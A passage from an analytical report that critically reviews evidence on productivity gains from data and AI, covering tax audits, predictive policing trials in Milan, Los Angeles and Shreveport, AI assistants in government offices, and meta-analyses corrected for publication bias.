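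A real agency could gain less than in the simulation for other reasons. Business owners may learn which entries on a tax return attract attention and change them. The best targets may also take longer to audit. If all the original audits took equally long and the replacement audits took twice as long, the agency would need 10 percent more staff time, and the gain per hour would be 26 percent instead of 39 (1.39 / 1.10 ≈ 1.26).

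An extra euro of recovered tax moves money from a tax evader to the state without producing anything new, so researchers can't add it to a country's output as they could an extra table from a furniture maker. Recovering the tax may still be worthwhile, for instance because honest businesses no longer have to compete with tax evaders.

### Robbery predictions in Milan

*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) studies KeyCrime, software that Milan's police began using in 2008 to predict robberies of shops, banks and other businesses. An old administrative arrangement made it possible to measure the software's effect.

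Milan has two police forces, the civilian Polizia and the military Carabinieri, which have similar staff and equipment. They divide the city into three sectors. At any time the Polizia patrols two and the Carabinieri the third, and they rotate about every six hours. Until 2010 only the Polizia had the predictive software. The time and place of a robbery therefore determined whether the force with the software handled it, and Mastrobuoni found no sign that robbers planned around the rotation.

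The software works with a small team of officers:

1. The day after a robbery, the officers interview the victims and collect video from security cameras.
2. They use the software to link robberies that share a robber or a vehicle.
3. The software predicts where and when the same group will strike next.
4. Patrols receive a report with likely targets, times and photographs.

This can work because robbers often repeat their earlier choices. In 70 percent of repeat robberies the group chose the type of business it had robbed most often before, and in 34 percent it returned to its usual neighbourhood.

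The software has no data on a group until the group has committed a robbery. If the software helps, the Polizia should do better than the Carabinieri only from a group's second robbery on. The figures for 2008 and 2009, which show the percentage of robberies that led to an arrest before the group struck again, fit this well.

| Robbery in the series | Carabinieri | Polizia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0 | 14.8 |
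| Second | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Third | 8.7 | 22.4 |
| Fourth or later | 5.8 | 14.5 |

Mastrobuoni estimates that predictions raised the chance of an arrest by 7.8 percentage points, after adjusting for the small gap at the first robbery. The standard error is 4.0 points, so this estimate alone is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Two further tests support it. Officers wait a day to interview victims, so patrols have no updated prediction when a group strikes twice on the same day. On those days the Polizia did no better than the Carabinieri, and its advantage appeared only once the update arrived. In 2010, prosecutors made the Polizia share its reports, and the gap between the forces almost disappeared. A general difference in skill between the forces can't easily explain all three patterns.

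The effect is large for this kind of crime, since the Polizia solved repeat robberies almost three times as often as the Carabinieri. But the comparison depends on few cases. The published percentages imply that the Carabinieri solved nine of 161 repeat robberies in those two years, or 5.6 percent.

That small number matters for Mastrobuoni's estimate of the benefits. If police have the same chance c of stopping a group after each robbery, and the group never stops by itself, the expected number of robberies is 1 / c. Mastrobuoni combines the results of the first two tests into a gain of 10 points:

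without predictions: 1 / 0.056 ≈ 17.8 robberies

with predictions: 1 / 0.156 ≈ 6.4 robberies

If the Carabinieri had solved 14 repeat robberies instead of nine, the first figure would be 11.5 instead of 17.8. The second figure is also calculated as if every robbery happened in a Polizia sector. With the Polizia covering two thirds of the city, the average chance of an arrest would be about 12.3 percent, and a group would commit about eight robberies.

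Mastrobuoni estimates that the software prevents 935 robberies for each year's new groups and saves businesses about €2.5 million, while the four officers who run it cost less than €100,000 a year. The savings are uncertain, with a standard error of €1.4 million, but the software would pay for itself even if the true savings were a tenth of the estimate.

If solving commercial robberies made up 2 percent of the police force's output, nearly tripling the success rate would raise its total output by less than 4 percent, so the increase does not mean that the police as a whole became three times as productive.

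### The 7.4 percent fall in Los Angeles

KeyCrime predicts the next move of a particular group. Most predictive policing software instead predicts which places will have crime, and police then patrol those places to try to deter it. Mohler, Short and colleagues tested this kind of software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that patrols using its forecasts reduced crime by 7.4 percent.

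Their model comes from earthquake research, where one shock raises the risk of aftershocks nearby. It divides the city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the risk of crime in each box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the usual crime rate in the box, and the sum runs over its earlier crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. A box therefore ranks high if it has many crimes every month or had one last night.

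Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes for each shift. The officers then received one of the two resulting maps, picked at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes when they had time. The trial lasted 510 days across the three divisions and covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

The software predicted crime better than the analysts did. In one Los Angeles division, its boxes contained 4.7 percent of crimes on days when officers didn't have its map, while the analyst's boxes contained 2.1 percent in the equivalent test. In two British districts, it predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the local analyst.

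The 7.4 percent doesn't come from comparing software days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues looked only at software days and estimated how crime varied with the number of minutes that officers spent in the boxes. They found about one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the 58 or so they would expect with no patrol in the boxes:

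4.3 / 58.17 ≈ 7.4 percent

The US Justice Department's website CrimeSolutions gets this wrong. It presents the 7.4 percent as an improvement over patrols that used the analysts' maps.

The random assignment doesn't remove bias from this estimate, because nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare. They had less time on days with many crimes, so days with more patrol would have less crime even if patrols prevented nothing. The 95 percent interval is also wide, from about 1 to 14 percent, before allowing for this bias.

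The same problem affects analyst days, so comparing the two kinds of day is safer. The estimated reduction per 1,000 minutes is 0.98 crimes with the software's map and 0.47 with the analyst's. The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be due to chance. Mohler and colleagues emphasise that only the first estimate is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the software's patrols prevented more crime.

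The most direct test is simply to count the crimes. Dividing the published totals by the number of days gives:

| Division | Crimes per day with the software's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on software days. If crimes happen independently of one another, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 percent lower to 5 percent higher. Some effects may also have carried over from one day to the next, which would shrink the measured difference between the two kinds of day. The trial therefore doesn't show that the software has a useful advantage, though it can't rule one out.

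The 7.4 percent also looks too large for the area that officers patrolled. In the division with a test, the software's boxes contained only 4.7 percent of crimes, so a larger fall would require patrols to prevent crimes outside the boxes too. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for a few hours. That is plausible, but patrols averaging half an hour a day in each box would have to deter a great deal of crime elsewhere to produce a 7.4 percent fall.

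Five of the seven researchers held shares in PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services, and two of them had founded it. They disclosed this in the paper. Their financial interest makes an independent trial more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### The trial in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, held such a trial in 2012, and RAND, an American research organisation, published its evaluation in 2014. The police matched six districts by crime level and randomly assigned three to use predictions. Their model marked blocks with at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three districts sent patrols to places with recent clusters of crime, as they had before. Both groups used overtime for the patrols.

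In a seven-month trial, property crime fell by an average of 40 crimes per district where police used predictions and 24 per district elsewhere, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 crimes per district is about 4.5 percent, but its standard error is 54 crimes. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly a 34 percent fall to a 25 percent rise, so the results are consistent with a 7 percent improvement, no effect or serious harm. RAND calculated that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it reduced crime by about 30 percent or more.

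R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites the Shreveport trial as evidence that more rigorous tests of predictive policing find smaller effects. It contrasts the trial with a pilot in Atlanta, where crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in two zones where police used PredPol and rose elsewhere. It is right to warn about simple before-and-after comparisons, because police may choose zones where crime is unusually high and about to fall anyway. But Shreveport is weak evidence for a small effect, because the trial was too small to detect any effect that wasn't huge.

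It is more useful as an account of what can go wrong in practice. The commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what to do in the marked blocks, but they never met. One commander sent pairs of officers who didn't have to answer ordinary calls, while the other sent single officers who had to answer them. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400, partly because officers willing to work the extra shifts were hard to find.

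In the first four months, crime fell by 35 percent in the two districts under the more active commander, compared with similar districts. RAND advises against concluding from this that predictions work when police use them properly, because the researchers looked at many subgroups and the two sets of districts had differed by as much in earlier years without any trial. Extra effort could also have reduced crime without the predictions. Some officers who saw the new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were.

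The districts with predictions spent 6 to 10 percent less on these operations than the others. Getting the same result for less money would be a productivity gain, but the shortage of volunteers is a simpler explanation for some of the saving.

### Displacement and recorded crime

A patrol may move a burglary to the next street instead of preventing it. Adding up the results in the patrolled places would then overstate the benefit to the city, as with business stealing among online sellers. The Los Angeles trial partly avoids this problem by counting all crime in a division. It would usually still count a burglary that moved three blocks away, but would miss one that moved to another division or another day.

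In Milan, Mastrobuoni checked whether robbery had moved to the surrounding province or whether criminals had switched to other crimes. Robberies in the province also began to fall around 2008, and other crimes didn't rise any faster than before. Displacement is also less of a worry because the main result is about arrests, and a robber in prison can't rob elsewhere.

Most of these studies rely on crimes reported to the police. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that many thefts go unreported, but point out that this affects software days and analyst days alike. That is a good answer when comparing days but not neighbourhoods, where reporting may vary with people's trust in the police or whether they have insurance. The problem is smaller for Milan's robberies, because businesses report nearly all of them so that they can claim on their insurance.

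### Unequal treatment of neighbourhoods

Unequal reporting matters even more when police use the records to decide where to patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 offences each, but police record 60 in the first, where they patrol often, and 40 in the second. Software trained on these records will send more patrols to the first neighbourhood. If officers there then notice more offences, the gap in the next forecast will be wider. People in the first neighbourhood will face more stops and searches even though the two places are equally safe.

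How serious this is depends on the data. The Los Angeles software used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which police mostly learn about from victims, so extra patrols should have little effect on the numbers. Shreveport's model also used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Arrests depend directly on where officers spend their time. After a few months, analysts also marked the maps with places where officers had recently questioned people. Commanders used these partly to avoid returning to the same places, which may have limited the feedback.

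In the Bangkok Post's *Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime*, Mastrobuoni warns that most predictive software doesn't distinguish habitual criminals from first-time offenders, which may bias it against first-time offenders in deprived areas. Police use KeyCrime to find particular groups that have already committed a robbery, so living in a poor neighbourhood doesn't by itself make anyone a target. But its descriptions include skin colour, build and clothing, and patrols could stop innocent people who fit them.

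Defenders of predictive policing can fairly reply that officers have always gone where they expect crime, and that analysts and patrol officers have biases too. A written rule is also easier to check than a hunch. But the estimates of benefits leave out the harm to people whom police stop without cause. Mohler and colleagues project savings of $17 million a year across Los Angeles in the costs of crime to victims, the police, the courts and offenders, but they count nothing for innocent residents who get more attention from the police. If that harm is large, the patrols are less productive than they appear from the crime figures.

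Biased data can also leave a neighbourhood with too little service. Turrell describes an app for reporting potholes that led a local government to repair roads mainly in affluent areas, because more people there owned a suitable smartphone.

### AI assistants and minutes saved

Besides inspectors, auditors and police officers, governments employ many people who write letters, take notes and process applications. Governments hope AI assistants will speed up this work. The UK government has estimated that digital technology and AI could bring savings and productivity benefits of up to £45 billion a year.

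Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society. Its researchers reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found little on large-scale use in government. Some studies reported gains and others reported losses. Many of the figures are people's own estimates of the time they saved, which people are bad at judging.

Some surveys have no option for saying that a task took longer, so their results can show a gain when there was none. If five officials each save 20 minutes a day and five others each lose 20 minutes correcting the assistant's drafts, the average saving is zero. But if the lowest possible answer is "no time saved", the survey average will be 10 minutes.

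Even an accurate number of minutes isn't a measure of output. Half an hour is 6.7 percent of a 7.5-hour working day, so it is tempting to report a productivity gain of nearly 7 percent. What happens to output depends on how people use the time:

| Use of the 30 minutes | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| More cases, handled equally well | Up to 6.7 percent more cases |
| 12 minutes checking the AI's work, the rest on more cases | About 4 percent more cases |
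| More care with existing cases | Better service, but no more cases |
| Longer breaks or waiting for other departments | No change |

In the institute's small study of social workers, staff who used AI to transcribe conversations hoped to spend less time on paperwork and more with the people they help. Some managers suggested they might give staff more cases instead. That could raise output at first, but the service might end up less productive if the extra pressure led to mistakes or resignations. Social workers also differed considerably in how long they spent checking the transcripts.

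Parker recommends checking self-reported time savings against observed productivity and tracking service quality, errors and user satisfaction over longer periods. A department could do this fairly cheaply by giving staff access in random order, as eBay did with its dashboard, and comparing how many cases they complete and how many need correcting. It would also need to subtract the technology's lifetime cost from any gains, which most studies don't do. Until more departments run such evaluations, reported time savings are better evidence that employees like a tool than that the public benefits from it.

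### Why governments adopt slowly

Turrell cites research that attributes slow progress with data science in UK local government to severe budget constraints and little appetite for innovative projects, especially ones that could fail. The European applications he mentions are modest. Estonia uses data science to detect whether farmers have mowed their land, and Belgium uses it to predict which child day care centres would be most efficient to inspect.

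Fear of failure can stop a project that is worth trying. For example, a council that spends £100,000 on a project with a 40 percent chance of saving £400,000 would gain £60,000 on average (0.4 × 400,000 − 100,000). But the manager has a 60 percent chance of having to explain a failure to councillors and the local press, and is unlikely to receive any of the savings. A large government could spread the risk over many such projects, while a small council may be able to afford only one.

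Parker adds that old computer systems, established working habits and the need to keep the trust of professionals and the public make it hard to introduce AI quickly. These difficulties are easy to miss in a short pilot, where enthusiastic staff may do a lot of extra work to make a tool succeed.

Policing is a partial exception. Mastrobuoni cites a 2012 survey of more than 500 US police agencies in which 38 percent already used predictive policing and another 22 percent planned to within five years. Many agencies, then, adopted it before the Los Angeles or Shreveport researchers had published their results. A police force that wastes money on useless software doesn't lose customers to a better-run competitor, as a company would, so it can easily keep using a poor tool or go without a good one.

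Money still influenced what police could do. Shreveport couldn't afford some of the commercial prediction software, so its analysts made the maps by hand, and RAND judged they couldn't have kept this up for more than about six months. In Milan, Mario Venturi, a police officer with long experience of robberies, developed KeyCrime in his spare time and let the force use it for free.

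## Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gain from data in the main company studies range from about 1 to 9 percent. The table compares their results. It leaves out the government programmes because nobody can express prevented injuries or solved robberies as a percentage of an agency's output. A dash means the published summary gives no interval.

| Study | Measure of data use | Unit of the effect | Output | Method | Estimate (percent) | 95 percent interval |
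|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 179 US firms | Managers' ratings of data-driven decisions | One standard deviation | Sales | Comparison of firms | 4.6 | 1 to 8 |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, 500 UK firms | Managers' answers on online customer data | One standard deviation | Value added | Comparison of firms | 8.8 | 0.5 to 17 |
| Müller and colleagues, 814 companies | Live analytics systems from one vendor | Having a live system | Firm productivity | Yearly vendor records | 3.75 | – |
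| Andres and colleagues, Netherlands | Any use of big data | Users and non-users | Value added per worker | Comparison of firms | 1.4 | −0.3 to 3.2 |
| Andres and colleagues, Germany | Any use of big data | Users and non-users | Value added per worker | Comparison of firms | 2.4 | −1.5 to 6.5 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, Portugal | Big data use by 2016 | First movers and never-users | Labour productivity | Reweighted comparison | 6 | 5 to 7 |
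| Brynjolfsson and McElheran, US plants | Strict test of data-driven decisions | Crossing the threshold | Value added | Same plants over time | 3 | – |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 30,000 US plants | Predictive analytics | Users and non-users | Sales | Comparison of plants | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Babina and colleagues, 2018 to 2024 | AI share of workers | One standard deviation larger rise | Total factor productivity | Changes within firms | 7.5 points | – |
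| Bar-Gill and colleagues, eBay sellers | Invitation to a dashboard | Access and no access | Weekly revenue | Random assignment | 3.6 | 2.6 to 4.6 |

Some of the spread arises only because the percentages refer to different things. Rough conversions exist for the unit of the effect, the measure of output and the noise in the data-use score. These are illustrations of what the estimate from the survey of 179 US firms would become under certain assumptions.

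### The unit of the effect

The 4.6 percent is the gap between two firms whose scores are one standard deviation apart. Most readers probably picture a different gap, the one between firms that rely on data and firms that don't. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average firm in the upper half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle and the average firm in the lower half is 0.8 below it. The distance between them is 1.596 standard deviations:

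4.6 × 1.596 ≈ 7.3 percent

Between the top and bottom tenths of firms, the distance would be 3.5 standard deviations and the productivity gap 16 percent. Both conversions assume that each step up the scale adds the same gain. The assumption of a bell curve is also doubtful, because answers could not go above 5 and the average answer on dependence on data was already 3.85.

For a yes-or-no measure, multiplying the gap between users and non-users by the measure's standard deviation gives the effect per standard deviation. If a share p of firms uses a tool, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the Netherlands, 32 percent of firms are users, so the standard deviation is 0.47 and the gap of 1.4 percent becomes about 0.7 percent per standard deviation. The Dutch score based on four kinds of data gives 1.3 percent. The US estimate, in the same unit, is 3.5 times the larger of these two Dutch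 figures.

### Sales or value added

In the US survey, the coefficient on materials is 0.54, so 1 percent more materials goes with 0.54 percent more sales. The 4.6 percent is the gain from unchanged purchases. But a firm that sells more usually buys more, and the extra purchases allow further sales. If purchases keep rising in step with sales, the rounds add up to:

4.6 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 4.6 / (1 − 0.54) = 10 percent

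Purchases then stay a fixed share of sales, so value added also rises by 10 percent. This assumes that staff and equipment don't change, that 0.54 is right for every firm, and that customers buy the extra output at the old prices.

The factory study of predictive analytics suggests that the real difference is smaller. Its estimate is 1.45 percent for sales and 2.3 percent for value added, a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.2 in the calculation above.

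Converting the US result to value added brings it close to the British 8.8 percent but moves it further from the Dutch and German results, which already refer to value added. The choice of output measure therefore can't explain why the official surveys find such small gains.

Labour productivity and total factor productivity can also diverge. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a 2026 working paper on European firms, attributes the productivity gains of AI adopters to capital deepening (more equipment and software per worker). Capital deepening raises labour productivity but not total factor productivity.

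### Noise in the score

The US score has a reliability (alpha) of only 0.58. Dividing the estimate by it reverses the shrinkage that random error causes:

0.045 / 0.58 ≈ 0.078, or about 8 percent

This correction works if the errors are unrelated to everything else about the firm and the regression has no other problems. Control variables would make the correction larger, because they explain some of the true differences between firms but none of the noise. If they explain 10 percent of the variance in the score, the reliability falls to (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.53, and the estimate rises to 0.084.

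The correction also magnifies any selection bias. If better managers account for half of the 4.5 percent, they also account for half of the corrected 8 percent. The correction does not add precision either, since the interval widens from about 1–8 percent to about 2–14 percent.

Applying all three conversions together gives 0.045 / 0.58 / 0.46 × 1.6 ≈ 0.27, or 31 percent. A single regression can therefore yield 4.6, 7, 8, 10 or 31 percent. Readers need both the unit and the output measure to interpret the 7 percent figure.

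### Selection and controls

Selection may matter more than any of these conversions, but no formula can correct for it, because its size depends on things researchers didn't observe. The best available hint of its size is how far an estimate falls when researchers add better controls. The Dutch estimate fell from 4.8 to 1.4 percent with a control for general digitalisation, and the factory estimate halved with controls for IT, education and management. The British estimate fell only from about 10 to 8.8 percent, but that study had no comparable measure of management.

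The US survey controlled for IT staff but not for management quality or for how many employees work online. If better controls halved its 4.6 percent estimate, as they did in the factories, it would fall to 2.3 percent. If they reduced it as much as in the Netherlands, it would fall to a little less than 1.4 percent. These figures are guesses, since nobody has run the regression, and controls can also remove part of a real benefit. Still, selection alone could account for most of the gap between the US survey and the official surveys.

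### Complements, firm size and timing

The estimates probably differ partly because the firms studied differ, for example in whether they have the complements that predictive analytics needed to raise productivity in US factories.

Firm size affects the gains because much of the cost of data work is fixed. A data team that costs €500,000 a year and cuts a firm's other costs by 1 percent pays for itself only if those costs exceed €50 million. Consistent with this, Andres and colleagues found a gain of about 4 percent for large Dutch firms when they analysed them separately. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* likewise finds that the gains from AI go mainly to medium-sized and large firms. Cheap tools can reverse the pattern. Among the online retailers that signed up for a ready-made dashboard, only the smallest gained.

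Both studies behind the 7 percent estimate cover large companies, so their estimates should be higher than one from a survey of mostly small firms. But firm size can't explain the whole gap. The estimate for large Dutch firms is measured in value added, and the US estimate measured the same way is up to 10 percent.

Timing can raise or lower an estimate. Brynjolfsson and McElheran attribute the shrinking gap between early and late adopters to learning and the gradual build-up of complements. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) found that average gains from AI were small, slow to arrive and short-lived. The gains were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for particular purposes, such as marketing or business administration.

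Earlier technologies followed a similar curve. The Behavioural Insights Team's *The impact of technology diffusions on growth and productivity* (2025), a review of 22 studies for the UK government, describes an n-shaped pattern. Information and communication technology (ICT) had modest effects at first, larger ones as firms learned to use it, and smaller ones again once it was widespread. One of the reviewed studies found that ICT investment accounted for 13 percent of British labour productivity growth in the 1970s and 47 percent from 1995 to 2000. If a data tool raises productivity by 0 percent in its first year, 4 percent in its third and 2 percent in its sixth, three studies could correctly report different gains because they measured it in different years.

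### Prices and quantities

Most of the estimates are based on revenue, so price changes can make equal productivity gains look different. Suppose two firms each produce 5 percent more from the same inputs. If one cuts its prices by 3 percent and the other raises them by 3 percent, their revenue rises by about 2 percent and 8 percent, respectively.

*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) describes one study in which industrial robots lowered consumer prices and another in which they raised productivity and profit margins mainly at firms that were already ahead, which may have kept prices from falling. Oil prices could have inflated the vendor study's result for oil companies in the same way, and some of the extra revenue on eBay may have come from rival sellers.

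### Why small studies find large effects

Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, which inflates the published average even if every study is done honestly. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points in the US survey and about 0.5 in the factory study. The table shows what would happen if the true gain were 2 percent and many research teams ran studies of each kind but published only significant gains.

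| | Standard error of 1.7 points | Standard error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant estimate (percent) | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance of a significant gain (percent) | 22 | 98 |
| Average published estimate (percent) | 4.3 | 2.0 |

If the true gain is 2 percent, a study as small as the US survey can find a statistically significant gain only by overestimating it, because only estimates above 3.3 percent are significant. By chance, a fifth of such studies would produce estimates that high, averaging 4.3 percent, more than twice the true gain. Nearly all results from the large studies are published, and their average is accurate.

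The 4.3 percent is close to what the US survey found, but that doesn't prove that chance inflated its result. A true gain of 4.5 percent would lead to the same estimate. The wider set of studies does lean the suspicious way:

| Study | Standard error (points) | Estimate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| US factories, predictive analytics | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| US survey | 1.7 | 4.5 |
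| Germany | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| UK survey | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The estimate for Portugal, 6 percent with a standard error of only 0.6 points, doesn't fit the pattern. Six results in different units are too few to settle the matter. Andres and colleagues also published their insignificant results, so the preference for significant results doesn't keep all insignificant ones from being published.

### How meta-analyses correct for it

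A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, and with enough of them it can test for this bias. Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2015), in *Does ICT Generate Economic Growth?*, fit a line through the estimates:

estimate = a + b × standard error

If b is above zero, less precise studies report larger effects, which is what selective publication would cause. The intercept a is the corrected effect, which a study with no sampling error should find.

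In the example above, the averages are 4.3 percent at a standard error of 1.7 and 2.0 percent at 0.5. A line through these two points has an intercept of about 1.1 percent, well below the true 2 percent. Using the square of the standard error instead gives about 1.8 percent. Stanley and colleagues report that the squared version also estimates effect sizes better in simulations. A meta-analyst who uses the unsquared standard error can therefore get a corrected estimate that is too low.

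Their working paper covers 415 estimates of how ICT affects national economies. Because the studies used different units, the researchers converted every result to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant. They found clear signs of selective reporting, especially in papers that mention ICT in their title or abstract. The corrected average was still about 0.20, which means ICT explains about 4 percent of the variation in growth that other factors leave unexplained. They call the effect "unexpectedly weak". It was even weaker in studies of productivity rather than growth.

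The published version, Stanley, Doucouliagos and Steel (2018), uses 466 estimates and reaches much the same conclusion. Rich countries gained significantly more from computers than poor ones did, and there was little evidence that the internet had helped either group. These results are for whole countries, so they are of little use for predicting a single firm's gains.

The correction is much larger for firms. Polák's *The productivity paradox* (2017) collected more than 800 estimates from over 70 studies and found strong publication bias. After correcting for this bias, the elasticity is only 0.3 percent, less than a tenth of what an earlier meta-analysis found. At that rate, a firm with twice as much ICT would produce about 0.2 percent more.

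Polák's corrected elasticity of 0.003 is hard to believe. If a firm's yearly ICT costs equal 3 percent of its output, that elasticity means an extra euro of ICT adds only 10 cents of output (0.003 / 0.03). Few firms would keep buying computers for that return. The correction may go too far, or errors in the records of ICT spending may hide much of the benefit. The result is good evidence that the published literature exaggerates the effect, but weaker evidence that the true effect is almost zero.

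Schneider found the same pattern for robots, in more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies. Of these, 57 percent show a significant gain and 3 percent a significant loss. The simple average of the partial correlations is 0.093, a small effect by the usual standards. Giving more weight to precise estimates lowers the average to 0.010. Schneider works for VDMA, a German association of machine builders, which has no obvious reason to favor this result.

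Some of that fall may not be due to publication bias. National figures average out random variation among firms, so the same percentage gain produces a higher correlation in national data than in firm data. Firm datasets are also usually larger, which gives them more weight. However, Schneider found strong evidence of publication bias with several other methods.

The same scale allows a direct comparison of two firm studies of data. With t as the estimate divided by its standard error, and df as roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients, the partial correlation is:

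r = t / √(t² + df)

For the US survey, t is 2.6 and df is about 650, which gives a correlation of 0.10. For the final Dutch estimate, t is 1.6 and df is about 25,000, which gives 0.01. The Dutch result looks larger as a percentage than as a correlation because a gain of 1.4 percent is small relative to the variation in productivity between firms.

### Meta-analyses of analytics and AI

Meta-analyses of big data itself report much larger effects. Oesterreich, Anton and colleagues (2022) combined 107 studies in *The role of the social and technical factors in creating business value*. They found an average correlation with firm performance of 0.42 for descriptive analytics, which reports what has happened, and 0.45 for predictive analytics. The correlation was 0.50 for systems that recommend or make decisions, but only eight studies covered those.

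These figures are not comparable with the 0.20 for ICT or the 0.01 for robots. Most are raw correlations, without controls for size, industry or anything else. "Performance" includes profit, market share, agility and the quality of decisions as well as productivity. Some studies relied on managers' own ratings of performance, so optimistic answers alone could create a correlation.

The results also vary widely. For predictive analytics, Oesterreich and colleagues expect 80 percent of new, similar studies to have a true correlation between 0.16 and 0.66. The situations studied differ so much that the average is a poor guide to the result in any one of them.

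The paper's check for publication bias is weak. It calculates that 54,302 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the average correlation for predictive analytics statistically insignificant. That many hidden studies can't exist, so selective publication is very unlikely to have created the whole correlation. But the check doesn't show whether the true correlation is 0.45 or 0.15, and it can't detect a bias that all the studies share. Unlike the research on ICT, the paper reports no average corrected for publication bias.

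Oesterreich and colleagues also conclude that people and organisation matter more than technology. But the averages are 0.47 for human factors and 0.45 for predictive analytics, with heavily overlapping intervals, so the data don't support a ranking. *What translates big data into business value?* (Oesterreich, Anton and Teuteberg, 2022) also concludes that people and organisation matter more, based on 125 studies in 26 countries. The two reviews appeared in the same year and cover the same field, so they probably share many studies and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

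Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, put the average gain from generative AI at 17 percent. They found some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in quasi-experiments, which use a change the researchers didn't control. One likely reason is that experimenters often choose a task that suits the tool, while a firm's accounts cover everything its staff do. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, sensibly review experiments and non-experimental firm studies separately.

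*AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a meta-analysis of people working with AI, and it updates automatically as new papers appear. In its October 2026 run, two checks for bias disagreed. One found that smaller experiments reported larger improvements from giving people AI. The other, which looks for gaps in the spread of results and fills them in, found no missing experiments and left the average unchanged. The larger improvements in small experiments are a reason to trust the large experiments more, but they don't prove that anyone withheld results, because the small experiments may have tested more suitable tasks.

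### The range that each design supports

The ranges below are 95 percent intervals where researchers published enough information to calculate them. Otherwise, they show the spread of the main estimates. All ranges are in the studies' own units, without the conversions used above.

| Design | Range (percent) | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' scores, comparing firms | 1 to 8 of sales, or 0.5 to 17 of value added | One standard deviation more data use |
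| Large official surveys with detailed controls | −0.3 to 3.2 in the Netherlands, −1.5 to 6.5 in Germany, 0.5 to 2.4 in US factories | Users and non-users |
| Same firms or plants over time | No detectable gain to about 3 | Data skills and data-driven decisions |
| Instrumental variables | About 0 to 12 | One standard deviation, or one step up in frequency |
| Random assignment | 2.6 to 4.6 | Revenue of small eBay sellers |

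The table leaves out the vendor study, whose method is unclear from its summaries. It also leaves out the 7.5-point figure for AI specialists, which is a total over six years and concerns a newer technology.

A gain of 2 to 3 percent fits nearly all of these ranges, with Portugal as the main exception. A gain of 7 percent fits the estimates based on managers' scores and those based on instrumental variables, whose intervals are so wide that they exclude little. In the large official surveys with detailed controls, a 7 percent gain is possible only for particular groups, such as large Dutch firms and US plants with a lot of IT equipment.

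## What the estimates show about AI and total output

The estimated gain of 2 to 3 percent is for firms that used older data tools. Applying it to AI and a country's total output requires assuming that AI affects a firm much as dashboards and forecasts did, and that the gains of adopting firms add up across the economy. The company studies don't establish either assumption.

### From forecasts to finished work

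Most of the studies cover tools that firms used between 2005 and 2020. Those tools gave people information for making decisions, whereas an AI agent carries out the work itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software development tasks.

If the furniture maker with 50 employees buys a tool that forecasts demand, the tool can save at most what bad forecasts cost. If unsold tables cost the firm €100,000 a year, the gain is at most 2.5 percent of its €4 million value added. The gain from an agent is instead limited by how much work it can take over. If it did the work of five of the 50 employees and output stayed the same, labour productivity would rise by 11 percent (50 / 45), before subtracting the cost of the agent. If it did only half of one person's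 work, the gain would be 1 percent. Estimates for data tools therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gains from AI.

Other lessons probably do carry over. One is selection, because AI also spreads first among firms that were already doing well. Another is the importance of complements. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records about past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Competitors who buy the same assistant would still lack KPMG's records. The time savings are the consultants' own estimates, and the figures for AI assistants in government offices have the same weakness. The evidence on delay comes mainly from American factories.

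### German firms that used AI in 2018

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-level Productivity* (2022, published in 2023), Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer analysed Germany's official innovation survey for 2018. Of its 5,849 firms, 409 (about 7 percent) used AI. The firms using AI had almost three times as many employees as the others and were far more likely to do research continuously. The table converts the coefficients into exact percentages.

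| Method | Gain in sales from the same inputs (percent) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, capital and purchases only | 14.7 | 9 to 21 |
| Controls for age, research, new equipment and industry added | 6.1 | 0.2 to 12 |
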